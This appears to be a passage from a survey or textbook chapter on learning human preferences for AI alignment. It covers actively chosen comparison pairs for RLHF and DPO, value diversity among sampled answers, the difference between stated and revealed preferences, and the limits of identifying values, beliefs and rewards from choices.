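| Film reviews, GPT-2-large | 175 of 1,000 prompts, with two answers each | The first 175 prompts | More reward for the same divergence |
| Film reviews, GPT-2-large | One of 28 pairs for each of 175 prompts | The first two answers | More reward for the same divergence |
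| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Pythia-2.8B | 50% or 60% of 160,800 pairs | The first pairs in the dataset | More wins when GPT-4.1 judged the answers |

In the film review experiments, a sentiment classifier measured the reward, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure 30 times for choosing prompts and 80 times for choosing answers. In the last experiment, GPT-4.1 judged each trained model's answers on 500 test prompts against the answers human raters had preferred. The chosen pairs produced better models at all three levels of randomness in the answers.

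These results support the theory, but the experiments with language models compared the method only with an arbitrary selection, which is easy to beat. The method beat serious competitors only in simulation, and running ActiveDPO as a single batch puts it at a disadvantage because it normally updates its choices as labels arrive. The dataset in the last experiment has only one pair of answers for each prompt, so that experiment could test the choice of prompts but not the choice among many answers. Both language models are tiny by current standards, as Han and colleagues acknowledge when they call for larger tests.

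The idea of designing these comparisons is slightly older. In 2024, Subhojyoti Mukherjee and colleagues proposed Dope for learning accurate rankings, and Antoine Scheid and colleagues designed comparisons for learning a linear reward. Both aimed to learn the preferences or the reward model, and neither considered the effect on the final language model.

More recent methods also change which answers the model writes. PILAF, introduced by Yunzhen Feng and colleagues in 2025, adjusts how the model samples answers during repeated rounds of training. The aim is for each update on the new comparisons to point in the direction that would improve the true objective. PILAF needs feedback from earlier rounds, whereas Han and colleagues' design works for the first batch.

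Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, choose pairs of answers in rounds by how uncertain the reward model is. To keep the calculation manageable, they estimate uncertainty only for the model's last layer, which has about 512 parameters. One answer in each pair is a likely winner. The other is either another strong answer or the one whose chance of winning is most uncertain, and a setting controls the balance between these two options. With 1,400 comparisons and the best setting, the reward model predicted 59.7 per cent of preferences on new prompts, against 56.1 per cent with randomly sampled pairs. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5 and 54.9 per cent.

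The 8.6-point advantage in the larger experiment is probably partly luck, because the experiment was a single run and it would be surprising if two and a half times as much data really made random sampling worse. The labels also came from another reward model rather than from people, whose preferences can change and who get tired of close calls, so the experiment leaves out some of the main difficulties with adaptive questions.

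### Choosing who answers

Developers can choose raters as well as pairs of responses. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) selects both together with a D-optimal design. The method accounts for raters who are reliable on some subjects but not others, so it might send a medical question to a doctor and a programming question to an engineer. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) adds the choice of whether a person or a language model does the rating, and suggests that a design might seek out a particular rater, such as a member of a minority group.

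This works well when one answer is correct and some raters are better at recognising it. When raters disagree about values, a model of expertise may treat unusual values as unreliable judgement. The design would then send fewer questions to people whose answers it can't predict from everyone else's. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that developers must similarly decide whether to drop raters who give too many unexpected responses. It finds that developers make such decisions in very different ways and often give incomplete reasons or none.

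### When all the answers are alike

Choosing pairs carefully can't help if no answer in the pool expresses what some people want. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every answer in the pool is secular, z is always zero for religious tone, so the comparisons give no information about how much anyone values it.

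To find out how common this problem is, they surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose from four answers to each. For most prompts, the researchers had selected three of the four answers to represent the two ends and the middle of one of two scales from earlier research on the World Values Survey. The first scale runs from traditional to secular values. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

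People in every country varied widely on both scales. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, which contained only 41 per cent of people's scores. Making the models' choice of words more random didn't reliably make the values in their answers more varied.

A developer who samples four answers from one of these models would get at least one traditional answer only 15 per cent of the time, on average, and at least one survival-oriented answer 30 per cent of the time. Sampling more answers is an inefficient way to fix this. If each answer had a 4 per cent chance of being traditional, which matches the figure of about 15 per cent for four answers, it would take 23 answers to have a 60 per cent chance of getting one. The real number of answers needed would be larger, because the chance is higher for some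 prompts than for others.

Zhang and colleagues reached 60 per cent with four answers by telling the model to write all four together and make them "represent diverse values", without naming any values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a survival-oriented answer rose to 53 per cent.

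They tested whether the extra variety helps by fine-tuning Llama models towards each of the four values, using prompts from the PRISM dataset. GPT-4o picked the answer in each set that best matched the value. When the answers came from ordinary sampling, the fine-tuned models expressed the value more strongly than the originals only about half the time, which is roughly chance. With the more varied answers, they did so 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Varied answers from one model also worked much better than ordinary samples from 21 models.

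GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results, so this experiment doesn't measure how well the models would satisfy people. But the judge was the same throughout, so the improvement must come from the pool of answers. If a model writes stilted traditional answers, though, raters might reject the style rather than the values.

Han and colleagues' method may be especially vulnerable to a pool of similar answers. It draws its candidates independently from the starting model and calculates each feature's importance from the same model's answers. If that model almost never gives religious answers, the criterion will give almost no weight to errors about religious tone, even if many users care about it. A developer should therefore check how varied the answers are before choosing pairs from them.

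The Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang and colleagues built with this kind of sampling, contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see directly where people disagree about the same answers. Such disagreement also means that the pairs worth labelling can differ from person to person. A choice between a religious and a secular answer may be hard to predict for someone we know nothing about, but easy to predict for someone who has already chosen five religious answers.

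### Showing or telling

If a system is to serve one person, that person could describe what they want instead of comparing options. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two approaches with 267 American adults. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI system that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices while writing. They then chose from 13 new pairs, and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict those choices. Its predictions could determine a person's bonus, so people had a reason to write useful instructions.

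| What the AI knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The advantage of choices over instructions is statistically clear but small, at less than half a question out of 13. It looks larger when compared with how much each improved Claude's accuracy. Claude was right 65 per cent of the time when it knew nothing about a person, and instructions added 6 percentage points to that, while choices added 9.

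Two choices were enough to match the instructions when they came from hard pairs or from a group designed to detect a well-known departure from standard theory, but not when they came from easy pairs. In the easy pairs, one lottery was clearly better or paid much more on average, so most people would probably choose alike. The result fits the formula for information, in which predictable choices add little.

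In one version of that departure, a person prefers a sure payment to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of the larger payment to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller one. The second pair divides both chances by four, so someone who maximises expected utility would choose the same way in both pairs. Each additional effect of this kind that a person showed lowered the accuracy of predictions from their instructions by 4.1 percentage points, and from their choices by 2.6 points. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show more of these effects have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words.

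The instructions that Claude wrote did better than people's own, so written instructions can convey most of the information that the choices do. People found them difficult to write. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's, and used words such as "highest" and "chance" more often, while Claude wrote about expected value.

People were also poor judges of which approach suited them. Choices worked better for 46 per cent and instructions for 28 per cent, with no difference for the rest. When asked which method the AI should use, only 56 per cent of those for whom one method worked better picked that method, which isn't clearly better than tossing a coin. Most picked the method they believed would work better, but they were often wrong. A developer who lets users choose between the two methods therefore can't assume that they will choose well.

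The main results were similar with GPT-5.4, but the models differed when they were given instructions that conflicted with the person's behaviour. Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time. A person's AI system may therefore act differently depending on how its developer trained it to weigh instructions against behaviour.

Testing on lotteries probably favours learning from choices over learning from instructions, because the new pairs of lotteries closely resembled the old ones. Ellis and Huang open with a traveller who asks an AI for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. Past choices would reveal that the traveller dislikes layovers only if some earlier menu had included one. The traveller could state this dislike in a single sentence, provided they thought of it.

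### Language models that ask their own questions

A language model can also interview the person. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) presents OPEN, a system that combines GPT-4 with a statistical model. To learn which news articles someone would like to read, GPT-4 first lists ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. The statistical model uses this ranking to set its prior. Each question compares two options with two features each. The ten features give 45 such options and 990 possible pairs, and the statistical model picks the pair with the highest mutual information. GPT-4 turns that pair into a readable question with example articles, and the statistical model updates its estimates after the person answers.

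Handa and colleagues tested six combinations of questioning and prediction methods, each with about 40 people. Each person answered questions for five minutes, then chose between two real New York Times articles 15 times. OPEN's predictions improved faster than those of any other combination. It did better than a version in which GPT-4 chose the comparisons, which suggests that the statistical model was better at picking questions. People who saw raw lists of features instead of GPT-4's wording gave much less useful answers.

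Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten features. These rankings predicted people's choices poorly, while the weights that OPEN had estimated from their answers predicted them much better. A ranking does not show how much more one feature matters than the next, which is needed to predict whether someone will choose a science article or one about politics and celebrities. This agrees with Ellis and Huang's finding that people know more about their preferences than they manage to state.

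GPT-4 made much better predictions when it asked open-ended questions than when it used comparisons, but still did worse than OPEN. Some people complained that it repeated itself or seemed to ignore what they had said. The experiment is from early 2024, and newer models may be better interviewers. They certainly seem better at learning from choices. GPT-4 made worse predictions than the statistical model when both used answers to the same questions, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well with Ellis and Huang's lotteries as a standard economic model fitted to each person's choices (74 per cent against 75).

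### What carries over from economics

The advice to avoid obvious choices and offer real trade-offs applies to essays as well as lotteries, as does the need to repeat options. If each answer to a prompt has its own score, Han and colleagues' theory requires the comparisons to link all the answers. Three pairs can link four answers, but choices from those pairs alone could never contradict one another. Adding a fourth pair that closes a loop makes a contradiction possible, so a developer who wants to check consistency needs more comparisons than estimating the scores requires.

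Economists also know the attributes of their options, because they set the prices and payoffs. The attributes of a text depend on who or what describes it. OPEN can learn only about the ten features that GPT-4 lists. Han and colleagues take their features from the language model's internal representation of each answer. In their largest experiment they compress it to 128 numbers, which need not correspond to anything a rater would recognise. If the compression loses a feature that raters care about, the design can't search for pairs that differ in it. Asking raters for reasons could help to find missing features, and 44 per cent of the comparisons in Community Alignment come with a written explanation.

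The Berkeley experiments collected fifty choices from each person about just two goods. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset has 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters but doesn't record who made which choice, so nobody can test whether any rater was consistent. The median rater made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. Liu and colleagues describe a reward model with thousands of weights, and even 67 comparisons are far too few to estimate a separate set for each person in a model like that. Developers therefore have to combine data from many people, which creates problems when their values differ. Ellis and Huang's two choices were very informative because Claude had already learned a good deal about how people generally choose between lotteries.

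Raters also have a different role from the people in most economic experiments. Sippel's students spent an hour with the snacks and videos they had ordered. The raters for Community Alignment earned between $28 and $90 an hour whichever answers they chose, and they sometimes judged answers to questions they hadn't asked. Developers may tell raters which qualities to reward. If the instructions favour caution, a rater who picks the cautious answer may prefer caution or may just be following the instructions.

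## Which value hypotheses can no choice separate?

A developer can find out whether a rater likes caution or is just following instructions by removing the instructions and seeing whether the rater still picks cautious answers. But some hypotheses about values are observationally equivalent, meaning they predict the same choices on every possible menu.

Bayes' rule shows why more data can't help:

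new odds = old odds × (chance of the answer under hypothesis 1 ÷ its chance under hypothesis 2)

If two hypotheses give every option on every available menu the same probability, no answer can change their relative odds. An observer who starts out thinking hypothesis 1 is three times as likely as hypothesis 2 will still think so after a million answers. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) makes the same point about tests. Any rule for turning the answers into a verdict will be wrong at least half the time under one of the two hypotheses. This is true even if people make no systematic mistakes, as all the examples below assume.

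Whether choices can separate two value hypotheses depends on which menus are available. For example, no budget with unequal prices separates the averager from the gambler, but a single pair of options does. An experimenter should therefore check whether a different kind of menu would separate two hypotheses before giving up on them.

### What lotteries add

Suppose Ann's utility for x dollars is x and Ben's is √x. If the options are all sure amounts, both take the largest, so their choices reveal only how they rank the amounts, which is their ordinal utility. A choice between a sure $4 and an even chance of $0 or $9 separates the two utility functions. Ann values the lottery at 4.5 and the sure $4 at 4, so she takes the lottery. Ben values the lottery at 1.5 and the sure $4 at 2, so he takes the $4.

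Choices between lotteries reveal cardinal utility, which includes both the ranking of options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. For Ben, going from $0 to $4 is worth twice as much as going from $4 to $9.

A ranking of outcomes can be too little information for even a simple decision. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a machine can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a risk, with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. It should take the risk if the prize is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. Someone who compares the three outcomes without error ranks the prize first and the loss last in both cases. These comparisons therefore never reveal whether the machine should take the risk, but a choice between the risky action and the safe one does.

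Random mistakes can also reveal cardinal utility. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person comparing the prize with the safe outcome would choose wrongly about 2 times in 100,000 if the prize is worth 11, and about 12 times if it is worth 9. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves that noisy comparisons can for this reason be more informative than perfect ones, but notes that the result relies heavily on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise. Asking about a lottery can reveal cardinal utility without relying on either.

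### One answer per person

Chambers and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, one person's choices between enough pairs of options can identify that person's ranking. Pairs may not identify the rankings in a population when each pair goes to a new, anonymous person. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, while in a second population all six possible rankings are equally common. Both populations split evenly on every pair, so these choices can't distinguish them.

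| | Two opposite rankings | All six rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the first option in any pair | 50% | 50% |
| Shares choosing A, B and C from a menu of all three | 50%, 0%, 50% | 33% each |
| People who take B from both {A, B} and {B, C}, or from neither | 0% | 67% |

If each person makes only one comparison, nobody could tell these populations apart, however many people took part. A three-way menu or a second comparison by the same person would separate them.

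*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that the same problem affects the training of language models. If half of the raters want more caution and the other half want less of it just as strongly, they split 50–50 on every pair of answers, as raters who flip coins would. A choice among three answers can distinguish the two groups. If the answers have caution levels of −1, 0 and 1, and caution has a weight of 2 for half of the raters and −2 for the rest, the three-option version of the Bradley–Terry model predicts that only 12 per cent will choose the middle answer, compared with 33 per cent of coin-flippers.

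A theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics makes this general. One choice per person from menus of at least three options identifies how values are distributed in the population if:

- each person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of known features;
- the features vary freely around the point where all the answers are alike;
- the answers people see don't depend on their values;
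- very large weights are rare enough.

Some value hypotheses can't be separated if each person chooses only once. For example, suppose half of the people in one population rank four fixed answers ABCD and half rank them BADC, while in another population half rank them ABDC and half BACD. The two populations produce the same choice frequencies on every menu of two, three or four answers. They differ in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, which only two choices by the same person can reveal.

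Asking each person to make many varied comparisons would also solve the problem, but the number needed per person is about the number of weights, which can be in the thousands.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way menus on simulated people who each had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person made one choice between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". An algorithm then sorted people into types by their choices and trained a language model for each type. The table gives the share of preferences that the best model for each personality predicted correctly.

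| Training data | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two phrases | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| Choices among three phrases | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Personalities known in advance | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Adding a third option helped in cases where, according to the theory, pairs fail, but the results stayed far below those for known personalities. Part of the gain may instead arise because a choice among three phrases contains more information than a choice between two.

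### What does a 50–50 split mean?

When raters split evenly on a pair, anonymous forced choices cannot show why. Saravanan and colleagues describe three possibilities. The raters may all be wavering, they may hold stable and opposite views, or they may have no preference and pick at random because the form requires an answer. A developer should probably average out the first kind of disagreement and personalise the model for the second. The third is a reason to ask a different question.

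Asking some raters the same question twice separates stable disagreement between people from disagreement caused by raters' own inconsistency. Suppose two different raters disagree 40 per cent of the time, while a rater who sees the same pair again changes their answer 15 per cent of the time. The gap of 25 points is due to stable differences between people. In Saravanan and colleagues' model, the measure of stable disagreement runs from 0 to 1 and is exactly twice this gap, so here it is 0.5. If raters flipped coins, both rates would be 50 per cent and the gap would be zero.

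An option to abstain can separate wavering from having no preference, but repeated questions can't, because both produce inconsistent answers. Developers can add a smaller set of repeated pairs to the ordinary data rather than use these more expensive questions everywhere. But the calculation assumes that only a rater's stable views link their two answers. If a rater remembers the first answer and repeats it, a passing whim will look like a settled opinion.

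### Majorities and averages

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. A rater's identity is one example. The standard raters judge by can be another, as when a developer merges helpfulness comparisons with harmlessness comparisons.

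Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about it, while the other 20 per cent, who have low incomes, gain 10. The average user then gains 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant to maximise average utility. If the low-income students gain only 1, the average user loses 0.6. In both cases, 80 per cent of users prefer the answer that leaves the grant out. They prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

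If every pair is equally common in the data, a reward model's Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by their Borda count, a voting score based on an answer's average chance of beating the others. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
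| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. Without C in the pool, A would win. A developer can therefore change which of two answers the reward model scores higher by choosing which other answers to include. Raters could also use C to change the result. If the 60 per cent who prefer A to B pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would win.

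*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that direct preference optimisation also follows the Borda count. It argues that a single model for everyone should maximise the average reward across types of user, and that this requires more information about the raters. Even a little of this information improves the result, and full feedback from each type of user is enough to learn the best model.

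Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting hidden context with a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. They tested it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In one version of the model, differences between answers accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores when it learned from helpfulness judgements alone, 77 per cent when it learned from harmlessness judgements alone, and 53 per cent when it learned from both. The model had therefore detected the conflict between the two standards without being told which one each judgement used.

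The ranges can also help a reward model avoid favouring harmful responses. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25 per cent of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Another version of the new model, which judged each response by the low end of its range, did so for 13 per cent, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only 2 points lower. But a wide range doesn't show where the disagreement comes from, because careless raters can widen it just as conflicting values can. Siththaranjan and colleagues count random errors as hidden context too.

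### Whose utility is larger?

An experimenter who knows how each user would choose between any two lotteries still can't calculate the users' average utility, because those choices don't determine the scale or zero of each user's utility. If we multiply all of Ben's utilities by 10 and add 3, the order of his expected utilities stays the same, so he makes the same choice from every menu.

Rescaling Ben's utilities doesn't change the choices we predict for him, but it can change which option is better overall when we add his utilities to Ann's. Suppose Ann prefers a film to a concert by 1 unit, and Ben prefers the concert by 1 unit. If we multiply Ben's utilities by 10, the concert is better for the pair. If we divide them by 10, the film is better. We can't learn which scale is right from either person's choices.

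Gifts don't settle the question either. If Ann pays for Ben's concert ticket, we learn how much weight she gives to Ben's evening compared with her own money, but not how much Ben gains. A less generous friend with the same beliefs about Ben would have kept the money.

In the Bradley–Terry model, doubling someone's utilities has the same effect on their choices as halving their noise, so no menu can separate the two. If Ann chooses a film over a concert 73 per cent of the time and Ben chooses the concert 88 per cent of the time, the model gives them utility gaps of 1 and 2. Ben may care twice as much as Ann, or he may care exactly as much and be half as prone to noise. Treating the gaps as strengths of feeling therefore gives extra weight to people who answer reliably.

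A common convention sets each person's best option to 1 and their worst to 0. If the only options in the college example are mentioning the grant and leaving it out, low-income students gain 1 from reading about it and everyone else loses 1. The average is −0.6 no matter how much the grant matters to the students who need it. A developer might have good reasons for weighting those students more heavily, such as what happens to applicants who miss out on aid, but those reasons can't come from the users' choices.

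### Beliefs or stakes?

Choices between lotteries with known chances reveal how much someone values each prize. In most real decisions, people have to judge the chances themselves, and then their beliefs can be impossible to separate from their values.

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) describes a woman whose husband is paralysed by an illness and may recover within a year. An observer wants to learn from her bets how likely she thinks recovery is. She may value money more if he recovers, because they could then enjoy it together. Economists call this state-dependent utility.

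Consider a bet that pays her x dollars if he recovers and y dollars if he doesn't. Here are two accounts of her:

- She thinks the chances are even, and a dollar is worth 2 to her if he recovers and 1 if he doesn't. The bet is worth ½ × 2x + ½ × y, or x + ½y.
- She thinks the chance of recovery is ⅔, and a dollar is worth 1 either way. The bet is worth ⅔x + ⅓y.

The second value is always two-thirds of the first, so both accounts rank every pair of bets the same way. The same construction works for any beliefs that give every outcome some probability. Choices depend only on the product of probability and value, and halving an outcome's probability while doubling the value of everything that happens in it leaves that product unchanged.

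Insurance has the same problem. Suppose she is indifferent about buying a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if her husband stays paralysed. She would lose $10,000 if he recovers and gain $90,000 if he doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think he has a 90 per cent chance of recovery. If it is worth twice as much to her when he recovers, she must think the chance is 82 per cent.

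Economists usually assume that a dollar is worth the same whatever happens, which lets them infer a unique account of a person's beliefs and values from their choices. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, points out that no behaviour supports this assumption over its rivals. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory made the assumption standard, told the economist Robert Aumann in a letter that the problem was "serious" but that he was "willing to live with it".

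For an observer who only wants to predict her bets, the ambiguity is harmless. It matters to a doctor who wants to know whether she has unrealistic hopes, or to an adviser who has better information about the illness. Told that the true chance is 50 per cent, the woman in the first account wouldn't change her bets, while the woman in the second would. (For the same reason, an observer who inferred a doctor's priorities from treatment decisions earlier had to assume that the doctor's view of the risks was known.)

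Her choices can also separate the accounts if she can influence the event. Suppose she can pay for a therapy that she believes raises the chance of recovery from ½ to ⅘. The second account multiplied the chance of recovery by 4/3 and the chance of not recovering by ⅔. To match her choices about bets with and without the therapy, it would have to use the same multipliers again. But ⅘ × 4/3 + ⅕ × ⅔ = 1.2, and probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so this account fails. Some economists have concluded that choices reveal beliefs only when people can influence events in this way. Baccelli disagrees, and argues that the problem of inferring beliefs from choices is less severe in theories where people don't simply maximise expected utility.

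Tsakas's own solution is to offer bets on something other than the outcome the person cares about. Suppose the husband takes part in a drug trial, and his wife knows that he has a 50 per cent chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. She cares whether he recovers, but once she knows whether he has, she has no reason to care which pill he took. Bets on the pill that count only if he recovers therefore reveal her true beliefs about the pill in that case, and the same goes for bets that count only if he doesn't.

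Suppose these bets show that she would put the chance that he had the drug at 60 per cent if he recovered and 30 per cent if he didn't. If r is her overall probability of recovery, then

0.6r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.5

and r is ⅔. Her probability that he recovers on the placebo, which is what she would believe if there were no trial, is 0.4 × ⅔ ÷ 0.5, or about 53 per cent.

The method fails if she thinks the drug does nothing, because her bets then reveal nothing about recovery. It also replaces the assumption that she doesn't care about her husband's health with the assumption that she doesn't care which pill he took, apart from whether he recovers. If the drug had lasting side effects, she might still care after he had recovered. Tsakas claims that the new assumption is much easier to defend, and in this example it clearly is.

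### Many rewards behind the same behaviour

These problems arise when machines learn what people want from their behaviour in tasks with many steps. A reward function gives each step a number of points, and the best behaviour earns the highest total. A discount factor below 1 makes later points count for less.

Skalse and colleagues group together reward functions that would produce the same data. Even unlimited data can only identify the group that contains the true reward function, not the function itself. This ambiguity is harmless if every function in the group gives the same result in the designer's intended use.

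| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| The behaviour of someone who always acts optimally | Every difference that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Behaviour with random slips, in two standard models | Temporary bonuses, and how an action's reward depends on its outcome |
| Error-free comparisons of stretches of behaviour | At least the scale, and sometimes much more |
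| The same comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise | Only the rewards of impossible steps |

A reward function can give a bonus and later take it back. For example, a robot might walk through a corridor to a goal, with a discount factor of 0.9. One reward function adds 4.5 points for entering the corridor and subtracts 5 for leaving it one step later. Since 0.9 × 5 is 4.5, the total for the trip doesn't change. Researchers call this kind of change potential shaping. Someone who only watches or compares whole trips can't detect the bonus, and a robot trained with it will still take the best route. A person who compared entering the corridor with standing still would reveal it.

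Nearly every kind of data that Skalse and colleagues study is enough for a designer who only wants the best behaviour in the same environment. The exception is error-free comparisons, which can't distinguish a prize of 11 from a prize of 9. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a system needs to know a person's true motives if it has to understand that person, but not if it only has to imitate them. They expect some ambiguity always to remain, because people can have several reasons for doing the same thing.

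### When the shape of the question hides the reward

Noisy comparisons look almost perfect in the last row of the table, which is based on the assumption that people compare stretches of behaviour of any length, including a single step against no step. Knox and colleagues examine the more usual case, where both stretches are equally long, and find that these comparisons can fail to reveal what the task is.

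Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, so it should hurry. If we add 2 points to every step, it gains 1 point per step and should avoid the goal for as long as possible. Comparing two three-step stretches can't reveal this change, because it adds 6 points to both. Comparing a two-step stretch with a five-step one would reveal it, because the shorter stretch has the higher total before the change (−2 versus −5) and the lower total after it (2 versus 5).

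Adding a constant to the reward for each step doesn't change which course of action is best if every course takes the same number of steps, as when a chatbot gives one answer to one question. But if the chatbot is rewarded for each turn and can influence how long a conversation lasts, the constant can affect whether longer conversations are better.

One-step comparisons also cannot reveal the discount factor. They can show that a reward of 8 is better than a reward of 5, but not whether to take 5 now or wait three steps for 8. Waiting is better with a discount factor of 0.9, which makes the later reward worth 5.8 now, but not with 0.8, which makes it worth 4.1. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known uses of human feedback to train language models rely on one-step comparisons.

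Knox and colleagues suggest that people may not add up points. Imagine two stretches of two steps each, one towards the goal and one away from it. Both lose 2 points, so someone who only added up points would be indifferent, but most people would surely prefer the first. Knox and colleagues therefore assume that people judge each stretch by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. They prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind always identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one, even if people make no errors and the stretches are equally long. In their experiment with a delivery game, regret also predicted people's choices better than the sum of points did. But this requires a stronger assumption about raters, that they can recognise good behaviour when they see it.

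### When the environment changes

Two reward functions can lead to the same choices in one environment but require opposite choices in another. Suppose a delivery robot can take the main road, always worth 4 points, or a shortcut, where it has a 50% chance of getting muddy. One reward function gives 10 points for arriving clean by the shortcut and 0 for arriving muddy. A second reverses these scores.

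| Chance of mud on the shortcut | Shortcut's value if clean is worth 10 | Shortcut's value if muddy is worth 10 | Main road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 90% | 1 | 9 | 4 |

An observer who watches an expert steer the robot at the first location can't tell which of the two reward functions the expert has in mind, because the shortcut is better under both. For the same reason, the observer doesn't need to know which one it is to choose the better route there. At a wetter location, the first reward function favours the road, while the second still favours the shortcut.

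Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's possible outcomes become even slightly more or less likely, then for any value you choose, some reward function fits all the old data and gives the action that value in the new environment. But when the change in likelihood is small, a large shift in value requires extreme rewards. If the chance of mud rises from 50 to 51 per cent, raising the shortcut's value from 5 to 15 requires a reward of 505 for arriving muddy and −495 for arriving clean. If rewards must lie between 0 and 10, the same change can shift the value by at most 0.1. A designer who can justify limits like these need not worry much about small differences between a simulator and the real world, though the limits don't help at the wetter location.

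Combining several kinds of data from one environment often doesn't help much either, since most of them leave similar things unknown. Skalse and colleagues recommend data from more than one environment. If the shortcut is worth 5 when the chance of mud is 50 per cent and 1 when it is 90 per cent, the rewards must be 10 for a clean arrival and 0 for a muddy one. The designer could also ask the expert to compare the two arrivals. One reliable answer would show which of the two reward functions is right.

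## Can choices separate values from mistakes?

A designer can find out whether an expert prefers clean or muddy deliveries by asking, provided the expert's answers reflect what the expert values. But people's choices don't always reflect what they value. Suppose a man buys cigarettes every morning. He would make the same purchases whether he thinks smoking is worth the money and the risk to his health, or wants to quit but fails each morning.

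Random mistakes can average out over many choices, but a systematic mistake biases choices in the same direction every time, so more data makes it look more like a preference.

### The perfect minimiser

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R, which scores what the person might do, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

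Suppose someone chooses (6,6) over (5,5). Here are two accounts of that choice.

| | Score of (6,6) | Score of (5,5) | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a large total | 12 | 10 | Picks the highest score |
| Hates a large total | −12 | −10 | Picks the lowest score |

The option with the highest total always has the lowest score in the second account, so the two people choose alike on every menu. Unlike the two delivery experts, they remain observationally equivalent in every new environment.

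The same trick works for people with biases. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R. Then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. So for every biased person, someone with the opposite values and the opposite biases would behave the same way.

Any values fit any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward function and produce what the person does, as a habit would. So an assistant that knows a person's behaviour perfectly but assumes nothing about the planner can't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its shortfall at least half of the largest shortfall possible.

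### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The natural response is that the perfect minimiser is a contrived explanation, and that we should prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Any account that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. Three absurd accounts come close to this minimum:

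- The person values nothing, and the planner just produces the observed behaviour.
- The person gets a point for doing whatever they in fact do, and takes every point on offer.
- The person loses a point for doing whatever they in fact do, and always picks the worst action.

Each adds only a few lines to a program for the behaviour. The twin with opposite values has only two extra minus signs, so it is almost as short as the original.

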